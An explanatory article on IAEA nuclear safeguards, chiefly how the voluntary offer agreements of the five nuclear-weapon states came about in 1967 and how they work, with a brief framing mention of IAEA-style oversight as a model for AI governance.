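# Voluntary offer agreements: why the nuclear-weapon states are barely inspected, and whether AI oversight would repeat it

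## What are nuclear safeguards, and which states must accept them?

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that countries are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, founded in 1957, that also promotes peaceful nuclear technology. Most of its inspection rights come from agreements that states make with it under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970.

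These agreements treat countries unequally. Nearly all countries must open all their civilian nuclear material to inspection. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) open only the facilities they choose to offer, and the IAEA chooses which of those to inspect. People who want an international body to oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often use the IAEA as their model, so the inequality has begun to matter outside the nuclear field.

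### Uranium, plutonium and the significant quantity

Every known nuclear weapon depends on highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to roughly 3 to 5 percent for most power reactors and to around 90 percent for weapons. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent or more. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms in the fuel of a running reactor, and a reprocessing plant must then separate it chemically from the spent fuel.

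Obtaining one of these materials is the hardest part of making a bomb, and civilian and military programmes use the same kinds of plant. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can make weapons uranium if its operators keep enriching, so inspectors track the material through civilian industry rather than only looking for bombs. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), inspectors put more effort into covering the quick routes to a weapon that use separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, or the plants that produce them.

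Inspectors are trying to detect diversion, which means moving nuclear material from its declared peaceful use to weapons or to an unknown purpose. Because the definition includes unknown purposes, they don't have to find a weapon or a secret workshop. They are justified in raising the alarm if plutonium is missing in an amount that ordinary handling losses and measurement error cannot explain, and the state cannot account for it.

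The IAEA measures missing material against the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* puts this at 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. That much uranium-235 is contained in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent, or 125 kg enriched to 20 percent. For natural uranium, which would need a great deal of further processing, the significant quantity is 10 tonnes.

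The IAEA also aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a set time. The limit is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready to use, three months if it is still inside radioactive spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched or natural uranium.

### How the yearly check works

The standard procedure comes from INFCIRC/153, a 1972 model text that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints in *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). A state must keep national accounts of all its nuclear material. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, it must also send the IAEA an initial report on the types and quantities it holds. After that, it reports imports, exports, stocks and movements, and supplies the designs of its nuclear plants.

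Inspectors then visit the plants and compare the accounts with the material there. Suppose a state declares forty containers of uranium powder at a fuel factory. The inspectors check the factory's books against the state's reports, count the containers, weigh and measure a random selection, and may send samples to a laboratory. The model text requires the IAEA to make its own measurements even if the books are consistent.

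Inspectors can't stay at every plant, so they leave seals and cameras behind. If the seal on a container is intact at the next visit and the recordings show that nobody moved it, the inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement instead of repeating it. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA had nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, acquired more than 2,800 satellite images and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field. Its staff is fairly small. The US Department of Energy counted about 270 inspectors around 2020, when verification cost some 148 million euros a year.

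The IAEA draws a conclusion about each state once a year. If it finds a breach, its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can report the state to the United Nations Security Council. But the IAEA cannot force its way in, as Iran shows. The IAEA (2026) told its Board in June that it had stopped all fieldwork in Iran in February and had been unable to verify some 440 kg of highly enriched uranium since June 2025. The European Union noted in *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had earlier declared at several facilities. Because of the accounting, we know roughly how much uranium is unverified, but getting inspectors back in depends on diplomacy.

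Even a state under full safeguards keeps some protections against inspectors. It can object to individual inspectors, although the Board may act if the state keeps refusing them. The IAEA may request only the minimum information it needs, must protect commercial secrets, and must be willing to review especially sensitive designs on the state's premises without taking copies. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as fuel for submarine reactors. It must tell the IAEA how much material it withdraws, but need not reveal classified details of the military activity. Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, is discussing such an arrangement with the IAEA, according to *Agenda item 5(c)* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026).

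### The two classes of state

Whether a state must accept safeguards depends on when it first exploded a nuclear device. Article IX of the treaty, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2026), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States did so in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, the United Kingdom in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it has built since. India, which tested its first device in 1974, could therefore join only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991.

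Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help non-nuclear-weapon states get them. The non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive or make them. Article VI also commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline and no procedure for checking whether they do.

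The main duty in Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states. Each must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, on its own territory and anywhere else under its control. A state that joins now must start negotiating a safeguards agreement with the IAEA by the day it joins, and the agreement must take effect within eighteen months.

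Article III requires much less of the nuclear-weapon states. Like every other party, they may not export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for producing or processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will apply to the material there. But they do not have to admit inspectors to their own plants, even civilian ones. All five have accepted some inspection anyway, a practice that goes back to American and British offers in 1967.

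### Three kinds of agreement

There are therefore three kinds of safeguards agreement. The third kind in the table exists because a few states never joined the NPT but still buy nuclear goods abroad.

| Agreement | States | What it covers | May the state keep nuclear weapons? | What the IAEA can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 184 non-nuclear-weapon states | All nuclear material in peaceful use | No | Declared material stayed in peaceful use; for some states, all material did |
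| Voluntary offer | United States, Russia, United Kingdom, France, China | Material at facilities that the state offers and the IAEA selects | Yes | Material at the selected facilities stayed in peaceful use, or left safeguards under the agreement's terms |
| Item-specific | India, Israel, Pakistan | Only the material, equipment and facilities that the agreement specifies | Yes, but not by using the specified items | The items under safeguards stayed in peaceful use |

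Item-specific agreements apply safeguards to particular goods, under rules from the 1960s that predate the NPT. If a foreign supplier sells a country a reactor on condition that the IAEA inspects it, safeguards cover both the reactor and the plutonium that forms in its fuel. A reactor the country builds for itself can remain outside safeguards. As Nuclear Engineering International points out, the IAEA does not have access to all nuclear facilities in India, Israel and Pakistan, so its conclusion covers only the items it inspects.

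The IAEA draws only a narrow conclusion about the five nuclear-weapon states. For 2024, it concluded that the material under safeguards at the selected facilities had either stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn as the agreements allow. The conclusion does not cover facilities that the state never offered or the IAEA never selected, and a state can withdraw material by the agreed procedure without affecting it. Under a comprehensive agreement, by contrast, no lawful procedure lets a state withdraw material for weapons.

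A weakness in comprehensive agreements came to light in Iraq in 1991. Inspectors had inspected only the sites that Iraq declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The main remedy was the additional protocol of 1997, a supplement to a safeguards agreement. A state that adopts the full version must tell the IAEA much more, for instance about uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and trade in specialised equipment. It must also give inspectors short-notice access to more places, including undeclared ones when questions arise. According to the IAEA's *More on Safeguards agreements*, states with comprehensive agreements that sign a protocol must accept all of it, while the nuclear-weapon states and the three states outside the NPT may choose which measures to accept.

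With a comprehensive agreement alone, the IAEA normally concludes only that a state's declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. To conclude that all of the state's material did, it needs the protocol and then a long evaluation for signs of undeclared activity. According to the European Union, the IAEA reached this broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still working towards it for another 63.

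### How many states are in each class

The NPT has 191 parties, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and whose status remains in dispute. Five are nuclear-weapon states and the other 186 are non-nuclear-weapon states. At the end of 2024 the IAEA was applying safeguards under 182 comprehensive agreements, and Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, making 184. The two non-nuclear-weapon parties not counted here are North Korea, where the IAEA carries out no inspections, and Equatorial Guinea, whose agreement has Board approval but was not in force by June 2026. The IAEA told the United Nations that ten non-nuclear-weapon parties had no agreement in force in late 2019.

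Additional protocols are less common. In mid-2025, 144 states had one in force, and 138 of them also had comprehensive agreements. The other six, India and the five nuclear-weapon states, had each chosen which measures to accept.

The number of states under safeguards is a poor guide to where the dangerous material is. In mid-2025, 99 of the states with comprehensive agreements had little or no nuclear material and so used a simplified arrangement, the small quantities protocol. The IAEA has been trying to tighten this protocol for twenty years. The original version suspended the state's duty to submit an initial report and the IAEA's right to verify anything on site. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion for states that keep that version. Fiji and Sierra Leone were among those that moved to the stricter version in 2024.

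The states with the most weapon-usable material have the fewest inspection duties. The United States and Russia hold most of the world's highly enriched uranium, and the five nuclear-weapon states together hold most of its separated plutonium, but Article III does not require any of them to let the IAEA count this material.

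## Why were the nuclear-weapon states left out, and why did they volunteer?

The nuclear-weapon states escaped compulsory inspection largely because the Soviet Union would not accept it, and the United States preferred an unequal treaty to no treaty. The United States and Britain later offered to accept inspections in order to win over allies with large nuclear industries, above all Japan, West Germany and Italy, which did not want inspectors in their plants while their competitors had none.

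Much of the negotiation took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, chaired jointly by the United States and the Soviet Union, which each put forward a draft treaty in 1965. The American draft provided only for the parties to cooperate in applying safeguards to their peaceful nuclear activities. That November, the United Nations General Assembly called for an acceptable balance of obligations between the nuclear and non-nuclear powers. By March 1967, the United States was working on a text that made safeguards compulsory, but only for the non-nuclear-weapon states.

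### What Japan and Western Europe objected to

Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community opposed this rule in 1967, according to a history by the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, printed with the *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. Their objections were mainly commercial. Inspections might interrupt production, for instance if a factory had to stop its machines for a stock count, and inspectors would see records and equipment that a company kept from its rivals. American and British firms selling the same reactors and fuel would have neither problem.

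West Germany was also afraid of communist spies. In March 1967 Adrian Fisher told Secretary of State Dean Rusk, in *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, that the Germans might accept a safeguards article if Washington assured them in writing that they could turn away Soviet inspectors. Japan's worries were more technical. Its ambassador in Geneva said Japanese industry disliked the IAEA's existing rules, and he wanted the treaty to mention only checks on the flow of material, according to an internal American history of the talks that the U.S. Department of State (2018) declassified.

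The Europeans had a further difficulty because they already belonged to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which had its own inspectors and formally owned the fissionable material in its members' civil industries. They wanted the IAEA to check Euratom's work rather than repeat it, but Soviet negotiators dismissed Euratom's system as self-inspection. France also belonged to Euratom, but it had nuclear weapons and did not intend to sign the treaty. Roberto Gaja, a senior Italian diplomat, feared that France might leave Euratom's controls as well and then draw nuclear investment away from its neighbours. US Assistant Secretary of State John Leddy, who heard this concern, doubted that investment would move.

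The obvious solution was to require safeguards in every country, but Leddy told Gaja that the Soviets would not accept them and that insisting would block the whole article. American negotiators were also reluctant to draw attention to the exemption. When they considered stating outright that safeguards would not apply in nuclear-weapon countries, their Geneva delegation warned that this would raise awkward questions about uninspected activities there. In November 1967, West Germany proposed instead that countries refusing safeguards should not share in the treaty's rights. Fisher advised Rusk that Moscow would find this unacceptable and Paris would see it as a provocation.

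### The offers of December 1967

American officials had had an easier remedy in mind since the spring. With his March memorandum, Fisher sent Rusk a draft message to President Lyndon Johnson suggesting that allied fears of industrial espionage would ease if the United States made it known that it was considering inviting the IAEA to inspect American peaceful facilities. The first soundings in Congress were favourable. In September Canada's representative at NATO said that, because the Soviets would never accept safeguards, his country might drop its own complaint about discrimination if the United States and the United Kingdom publicly agreed to accept them.

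Johnson announced the offer on 2 December 1967, in a speech for the 25th anniversary of the first sustained nuclear chain reaction. *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States*, a 1988 review by von Baeckmann, an adviser in the IAEA's safeguards department, reprints the wording. Johnson said that once safeguards applied under the treaty, the IAEA could apply them to all American nuclear activities "excluding only those with direct national security significance". He added that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself. On 4 December a British minister told the House of Commons that the United Kingdom would offer something similar, with exclusions only for national security reasons.

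Italy's president welcomed the speech at once, and Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, called it a significant step towards equality. But it did not end the deadlock. When NATO's ambassadors met on 6 December, West Germany still wanted assurances, including one that safeguards would be reciprocal and non-discriminatory, and Italy could not support any of the three drafts under discussion. Around the same time, a State Department official proposed replacing compulsory safeguards with a general appeal to work towards a safeguards system. So the realistic alternative to unequal inspection was probably no compulsory inspection at all.

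The superpowers agreed on a text in January 1968, and the treaty opened for signature in July. It's unclear how much the offers helped. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation calls them instrumental, citing public statements by West Germany, Japan and others. The U.S. Department of State history suggests a more modest effect, in which the offers dealt with the complaint about American and British competitors but did not end the quarrel over Euratom. West Germany, Italy and Japan signed the treaty but did not ratify it until 1975 and 1976.

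### Australia's answer to a doubled budget

Johnson's promise was very broad, and governments had to work out its cost after the treaty took effect in March 1970. That June, a committee open to all IAEA members began drafting the content of the new safeguards agreements (IAEA, 1971). Nearly fifty governments took part, and money was one of their hardest subjects. They realised that the United States and Britain were offering as many facilities for inspection as all the non-nuclear-weapon states had combined. Inspecting all of them would have doubled the safeguards budget, and about half of the inspected facilities would have been in two countries that were free to make nuclear weapons anyway.

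In the *Briefing background paper for Australian delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee*, Australian officials were already warning that existing safeguards methods, applied to growing nuclear industries, could become extremely expensive within twenty years and still be inefficient. They were also thinking about trade secrets. One rule set out in the *Brief for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* would have let a non-nuclear-weapon state keep inspectors out of a plant if access would injure its commercial interests. The inspectors would then have measured only the material going in and coming out.

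Australia and several other non-nuclear-weapon states proposed a way to honour the two offers at a reasonable cost. The IAEA would carry out full inspections in the United States and the United Kingdom only at plants that were of advanced design or sensitive for international competition. All other eligible plants would get lighter checks. Italy, Japan and West Germany, which had pressed the original complaint, endorsed the idea.

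The Australian criteria are an odd way to choose plants if the aim is to catch diversion. Suppose the United States had fifty ordinary reactors, an old store full of plutonium, and a new fuel factory whose process gave its owner an edge over foreign rivals. An inspector worried about bombs would go to the plutonium store first. Under these criteria, the inspector would go to the fuel factory, because German and Japanese competitors want the American firm to accept the same interruptions, and the same outsiders near its equipment, as they do.

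In the preamble to its agreement, the United States said it had made the offer to encourage countries to join the treaty, by showing them that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. The preamble also says that the agreement's purpose necessarily differs from that of an ordinary safeguards agreement, and that the IAEA should spend no more than this purpose requires. Britain gave the same commercial reason in the preamble to its agreement. When the American agreement came before the IAEA's Board in 1976, the Director General said that inspectors would follow the Australian criteria.

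The offers could therefore succeed even if inspectors never detected anything. They were meant to spread a commercial burden more evenly, and a visit to an American factory did that even if the United States later moved the factory's material into a weapons programme, as the agreement allowed. But the IAEA did less than the committee had in mind. According to von Baeckmann, the suggestion at the time was to spend between a fifth and a third of the effort needed for full coverage, and by 1988 the IAEA had never reached even that level.

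Later experience suggests that the allies had overestimated the burden of inspections, at least financially. In a 1985 article, *L'offre volontaire des Etats-Unis*, the American arms control official Houck reports that Exxon put the cost of IAEA inspections at 0.1 percent of the total cost of making fuel at its factory. Exxon started its stock count just before the normal weekend shutdown and handed over its figures one area at a time. The inspectors worked through the evenings and the weekend so that production could restart on schedule. We should be a little careful with this figure, because no other American operator had made an estimate and Houck himself attributes the low cost to excellent cooperation.

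Trade secrets also proved manageable, even at centrifuge enrichment plants, where the design of the machines is highly sensitive. Six countries worked with IAEA and Euratom inspectors on a method that lets inspectors look inside the centrifuge halls to confirm that the plant makes only low-enriched uranium, while protecting the details of how the machines work.

### France, the Soviet Union and China follow

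The British agreement took effect in August 1978 and the American one in December 1980. France, still outside the treaty, completed its negotiations in 1978, and its agreement took effect in September 1981. The stated aim was to encourage ever more states to accept safeguards.

The Soviet Union, whose refusal had shaped the treaty, concluded an agreement in February 1985 that took effect in June. It offered only some of its power stations and research reactors. In the preamble it said it wanted to promote membership of the treaty, develop the IAEA's safeguards further, and encourage more states to accept them. China announced in 1985 that it would open some civil facilities, and signed its agreement in September 1988. The agreement took effect a year later, before China had joined the treaty.

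Governments still tend to explain the voluntary offers in commercial terms. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Voluntary Offer Agreement* defines such agreements in general, including China's, as a response to fears that safeguards would put the industries of non-nuclear-weapon states at a disadvantage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *International Safeguards* gives much the same reason, but only for the American agreement. This explanation describes well what the UK and the US were doing in 1967. It fits the later offers less well, since in the aims stated above, France and the Soviet Union spoke of setting an example and did not mention competition.

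### Is there anything for inspectors to verify?

Defenders of the exemption often argue that inspecting a nuclear-weapon state is futile. Japan has promised not to make nuclear weapons, and inspectors check whether it is keeping that promise. If 8 kg of plutonium went missing there, Japan might be breaking it. The United States has made no such promise and already has thousands of warheads. If the same amount moved from a civil store to an American weapons plant, inspectors would learn only that the country could make one more warhead.

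Von Baeckmann conceded most of this, although he worked for the inspectorate. He wrote that safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states make no direct contribution to non-proliferation. They cover a small fraction of those states' nuclear material, and a state can withdraw even that by notifying the IAEA.

He defended them on other grounds, arguing that they had helped persuade other countries to accept inspection and gave the IAEA somewhere to train its inspectors and try out new methods. At a British centrifuge plant, for example, inspectors developed a simple yes-or-no measurement for highly enriched uranium in the pipes, which is useful at any centrifuge plant. Inspection at both ends also helps the IAEA confirm shipments between nuclear-weapon states and other countries. Some of the material is also covered by a promise, because nuclear-weapon states have accepted safeguards on it under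 separate agreements.

The IAEA can get most of these benefits by inspecting a handful of plants, so they justify some inspection but nowhere near full coverage.

A stronger reply is that the missing promise was a political choice. A nuclear-weapon state could keep its arsenal and still promise that its civil plants would never supply it. Inspectors could then check for a definite breach, such as a single shipment from a civil store to a weapons plant. Von Baeckmann expected inspection to matter more if agreements to reduce nuclear weapons came into force, because inspectors could then verify that civil material was not refilling military stocks. A treaty ending the production of weapons material would also make inspection matter more. The futility argument is therefore right about the existing agreements, but it does not justify how little the five states promised.

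### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

The argument from cost is that the IAEA has a limited budget, even if inspecting the nuclear-weapon states has some value. Inspectors who spend a day counting fuel at an American reactor can't spend it in a country where a missing fuel assembly could be the first sign of a weapons programme. This was a concern in 1988, when the IAEA was short of money and von Baeckmann noted suggestions to cut inspection of the nuclear-weapon states even further.

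However, the severity of the trade-off depends on the budget. The 1970 committee assumed that the money would come from the IAEA's ordinary funds, but the five governments could pay for the extra inspections themselves. Doubling the verification budget would cost little compared with what any of the five spends on its nuclear forces. The IAEA could also inspect a random sample of plants, which would cost much less than full coverage and still leave every operator unsure whether its plant would be next.

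Expanding inspections would still have practical limits. The five nuclear-weapon states now run more than half of the world's power reactors, so the job has hardly shrunk since 1970. The IAEA has a small inspectorate and would have to recruit and train many more people. Cost therefore seems a good reason to choose plants carefully and expand slowly, but a poor reason to leave things as they are indefinitely, particularly when the states that benefit from the exemption could afford to cover it.

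### Is the exemption unjust?

India took part in the Geneva negotiations but refused to sign the treaty. It argued that a fair treaty would restrain countries with nuclear weapons as well as those without them, but this one let five countries keep building them and required inspections everywhere else. Indian governments have called the treaty discriminatory ever since. Some American allies had made a milder version of the same complaint. Gaja told the Americans that Italy's constitution ruled out treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return.

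The usual defence of this inequality is that there would have been no treaty without it. Neither superpower was about to disarm in 1968, and letting every country build nuclear weapons would have been equal but much more dangerous. The nuclear powers also accepted a duty to negotiate towards disarmament, though it has no deadline. Sceptics add that India had its own reasons for keeping the option of building nuclear weapons, since China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. But India's complaint could be sound even if its motive was selfish.

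The voluntary offers do little to answer India's objection that the treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons but would require India to give up its own. Inspecting every civil plant in the United States would leave a Japanese fuel company with no grounds for complaint, but it would not change those terms for India. The treaty's parties have not softened their position. According to the United Nations, at a preparatory meeting in 2024 they called on the states outside the treaty to join without preconditions, as non-nuclear-weapon states.

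The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group made up mostly of developing countries, argues from inside the treaty. According to a United Nations record of another 2024 meeting, it insisted on a clear line between legal safeguards obligations and voluntary confidence-building measures, and warned the IAEA against turning the voluntary ones into duties. The warning has some force, because countries that already accept full inspection have come under steady pressure to adopt the whole additional protocol, which nobody asks of the nuclear-weapon states. But a non-nuclear-weapon state is legally free to refuse the protocol. The Movement also supported strict inspection in the same statement, reaffirming that suppliers should demand full safeguards before they sell nuclear material to any non-nuclear-weapon state.

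### What the review conferences have asked for

Parties to the treaty meet about every five years to review it, which gives the non-nuclear majority a regular chance to ask for more inspection of the nuclear-weapon states. In 1985 the parties welcomed the four voluntary agreements that then existed and recommended a study of whether it would be practical and affordable to cover more civil plants in those states.

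In 2010 the conference went a little further. In Action 30 of the United Nations' *Final Document* (2010), it called for safeguards to be applied more widely to peaceful facilities in the nuclear-weapon states, as economically and practically as possible and within the IAEA's resources. It also stressed that comprehensive safeguards and additional protocols should apply universally once nuclear weapons had been completely eliminated.

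Action 30 is weakly worded. It sets no date, number of facilities or means of paying for inspections, and it leaves full inspection until after disarmament, although inspecting civil plants earlier might help build the confidence that disarmament needs. Still, all five nuclear-weapon states agreed to it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016) explains that the parties reached consensus only on the forward-looking conclusions, which include Action 30. The conference president took sole responsibility for issuing the review of past performance.

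The 2026 conference produced no agreed statement on the matter. It met in New York from 27 April to 22 May, and its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, proposed four versions of an outcome document, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). None won consensus. Elbahtimy notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) that this was the first time three review conferences in a row had failed.

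Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) lists the conflict in the Middle East and Iran's nuclear programme among the main disputes. The argument about safeguards was mainly about Iran's compliance. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* quotes a draft paragraph that expressed concern about unresolved safeguards issues and breaches of safeguards agreements.

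The 2010 text is therefore the latest that all the parties have accepted. Twelve countries, including Australia, Germany and Japan, said in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026) that commitments from earlier conferences remain valid and that states should implement them in full. On that view, the five nuclear-weapon states are still committed to wider inspection of their civil plants, though nobody has specified how quickly this should happen.

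## How does a voluntary offer agreement work?

Under a voluntary offer agreement, inspectors at a selected plant do much the same work as they would in Germany or Japan. The main difference is that the state decides which plants to offer for inspection and can later withdraw them.

The American agreement is useful to examine in detail because it makes a broad commitment and clearly states the ways out of it. The United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency signed it in Vienna in November 1977, and it took effect three years later.

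### How a facility gets onto the list

Article 1 of the US agreement requires the United States to permit safeguards on the nuclear material in all its facilities, excluding only those "associated with activities with direct national security significance". Read literally, this makes every ordinary nuclear power station eligible for safeguards. But the agreement does not define direct national security significance, and the same article lets the United States add facilities to the eligible list or remove them as it deems appropriate. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which reproduces the text, reads it to mean that the United States alone decides which facilities are eligible.

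If American officials left an ordinary civil reactor off the list, the IAEA could ask for consultations or take a dispute about the agreement's wording to arbitration. It would have no right to enter the reactor in the meantime, because it can select facilities only from the current list.

The US government reviews civil sites that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses or the Department of Energy owns, and puts those it clears on the eligible facilities list. The review can be slow. The 2019 list was still awaiting approval in December 2020, according to the Commission's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*.

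### How the IAEA selects and inspects

The IAEA alone decides which listed facilities to inspect, and the United States cannot veto a particular choice. However, the IAEA must choose in a way that lets the United States avoid discriminating between American companies in similar positions. If two firms make the same fuel and inspectors visit only one, that firm bears a burden that its rival does not.

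In the 1980s the IAEA rotated its inspections, selecting a different commercial fuel factory and two different power reactors about every two years and releasing the previous ones. This was fair to the companies but made it hard to keep track of uranium. Under Article 3, safeguards cover only the material in currently selected facilities, so when inspectors left a factory, they also stopped tracking the material in it. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, a gap like that would defeat the purpose of the accounting.

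Once the IAEA has selected a facility, the agency must follow the same procedures it uses at similar facilities in non-nuclear-weapon states. The government must send its first report on the nuclear material within thirty days of the end of the month in which the IAEA made its choice. The two sides also negotiate detailed rules for the plant, including the points that inspectors may routinely visit. They are supposed to finish within ninety days, but inspectors can start before the rules are finished. The IAEA selected its first American plants in early 1981, and inspectors visited them while negotiators worked on the rules, which took effect a year later.

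Each side pays its own costs, so the IAEA must pay for its inspections at any American plant it selects. This gives it a reason to select few plants, even from a long list.

### Plants that only send reports

A protocol to the 1977 agreement created a lighter kind of selection, which grew out of the Australian proposal. Supporters of that proposal had wanted every eligible American facility to submit designs and accounts even if inspectors never came, but the IAEA feared the paperwork would overwhelm its staff. As a compromise, the protocol let the IAEA require reports from all, some or none of the facilities.

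At a reporting-only plant, the operator supplies design information, keeps records for at least five years and sends the same kinds of accounting reports as a fully selected plant. IAEA staff may visit, with a week's notice, to check that the building matches its description. They don't carry out routine inspections, so they have the plant's figures but haven't measured the material themselves.

If the IAEA later selects a plant under this arrangement for full inspection, the rules already agreed carry over as far as they fit. The IAEA can also move a plant from full inspection to reporting only.

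### The two ways out

The United States can remove a whole facility from the list under Article 34, or withdraw nuclear material from a facility that stays on the list under Article 12. Before removing a selected facility, it must tell the IAEA the removal date and the quantity and composition of the material inside. It may remove the facility without advance notice in exceptional circumstances, which the agreement does not define. It must also notify the IAEA before withdrawing material to send to an unlisted site, and safeguards on that material end when it leaves.

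The United States doesn't have to give a reason in either case, and the IAEA cannot refuse. A civil plant can therefore lawfully supply a military programme if the government sends the notice first.

But Article 22 limits some of the withdrawals. The United States had accepted inspection of certain material under earlier agreements, and running two sets of safeguards would have been wasteful. So the IAEA suspends the older safeguards, and it and the United States must make sure that an equivalent amount and type of material stays under the 1977 agreement. In August 1981, for example, the IAEA selected a closed government research reactor with plutonium in storage, which satisfied an existing obligation to safeguard two kilograms of plutonium. The United States could withdraw that plutonium only if it replaced it with similar plutonium elsewhere.

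The agreement as a whole is also easier to leave than a comprehensive one. Either side may end it with six months' notice if they have consulted about changing it and failed to agree. A non-nuclear-weapon state cannot end its agreement this way while it remains in the NPT.

### "Not withdrawn" and "not diverted"

According to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, the only purpose of inspections under a comprehensive agreement is to verify that nuclear material is not diverted to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. Under the American voluntary offer agreement, inspectors instead verify that material in the selected facilities is "not withdrawn, except as provided for in this Agreement."

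If the US government notifies the IAEA, it can send a tonne of uranium from a selected plant to a weapons factory. The agreement provides for such withdrawals, so the IAEA has no grounds to object. But if someone forgets to give notice, sending the same uranium to an unlisted university laboratory for harmless research is a breach of the agreement.

In Japan the results would be reversed. The university could have the uranium as long as Japan reported the transfer and inspectors could follow it, but the shipment to a weapons factory would be unlawful even if Japan gave notice of it.

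Inspectors in the United States can still discover that nuclear material has left safeguards without the proper procedure, and their stated objective is to detect this in good time when a significant quantity is involved. But a government that can take its uranium openly has little reason to take it secretly, unless it wants to hide the move from other countries or has promised a foreign supplier to keep that uranium in civil use.

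Even an open withdrawal may not become public. The IAEA can pass details to its Board of Governors, but it may publish only summarised information about the safeguarded material, and only if the Board decides to and the United States agrees.

### One enrichment plant in two countries

The Portsmouth gas centrifuge plant in Ohio went through the whole process in two years. The Department of Energy was building it to enrich uranium for power stations. We can compare it with a similar plant in the Netherlands, a non-nuclear-weapon state. The Dutch share a comprehensive agreement with several neighbours, which appears in Euratom's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Belgium, the Kingdom of Denmark* (1978).

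The United States added Portsmouth to its list in July 1983. If it had left the plant off as too sensitive, inspectors would have had no access and the IAEA would have had no obvious breach to report. The Dutch government has no such choice, because its plant comes under safeguards on the grounds that it will hold nuclear material. The government must supply the design before the material arrives, and leaving the plant out of its declarations would be a serious breach.

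In August the IAEA selected Portsmouth for inspection. If it had not, the plant would have stayed on the list without inspections. The United States could not have vetoed the choice, but it could have taken the plant off the list. In the Netherlands the IAEA has an obligation as well as a right to apply safeguards, so neither side can exclude the plant there.

Inspections at Portsmouth ran from August 1983 to July 1985 and included a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls. Inspectors at a Dutch plant would do the same kind of work, and the same formula would limit their time.

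To see how that limit works, suppose that the plant sends out 500 tonnes of uranium a year, enriched to 4 percent, and ignore the depleted uranium left over. The agreements measure material in effective kilograms, which give more weight to higher enrichment. For this uranium, the number of effective kilograms is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment:

500,000 kg × 0.04 × 0.04 = 800 effective kilograms

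For a plant that handles uranium enriched to no more than 5 percent, the annual maximum is 100 inspector-days plus 0.4 days for each effective kilogram:

100 + (0.4 × 800) = 420 inspector-days

An inspector-day is one inspector with access to the plant for up to eight hours, so this would allow slightly more than one inspector on an average day. For a plant that handled plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the maximum would be 30 times the square root of the effective kilograms, or about 850 inspector-days for 800 effective kilograms. A power reactor gets at most 50. Within these limits, the IAEA must keep routine inspections to the minimum it needs.

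Either government could cause some delay during inspections by objecting to an individual inspector or by asking for special limits on access in unusual circumstances. If it asked for limits, it would have to work out promptly with the IAEA how inspectors could still do their job, and the Director General would report the arrangement to the Board.

A flat refusal would be more serious. The Board could call on either government to comply and report it to the UN Security Council if it didn't. The Board did this to Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions. The United States could veto any sanctions on itself, but it probably wouldn't need to, because it could lawfully end the inspections by removing the plant from the list.

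The United States took the real plant off the list because the Department of Energy had cancelled the centrifuge project in June 1985 and workers had removed the nuclear material in July. If the United States had wanted to make uranium for weapons there, it could have used the same procedure to take the plant off the list. Inspectors would have known how much material was in the plant on its last day on the list, but not what happened to it afterwards.

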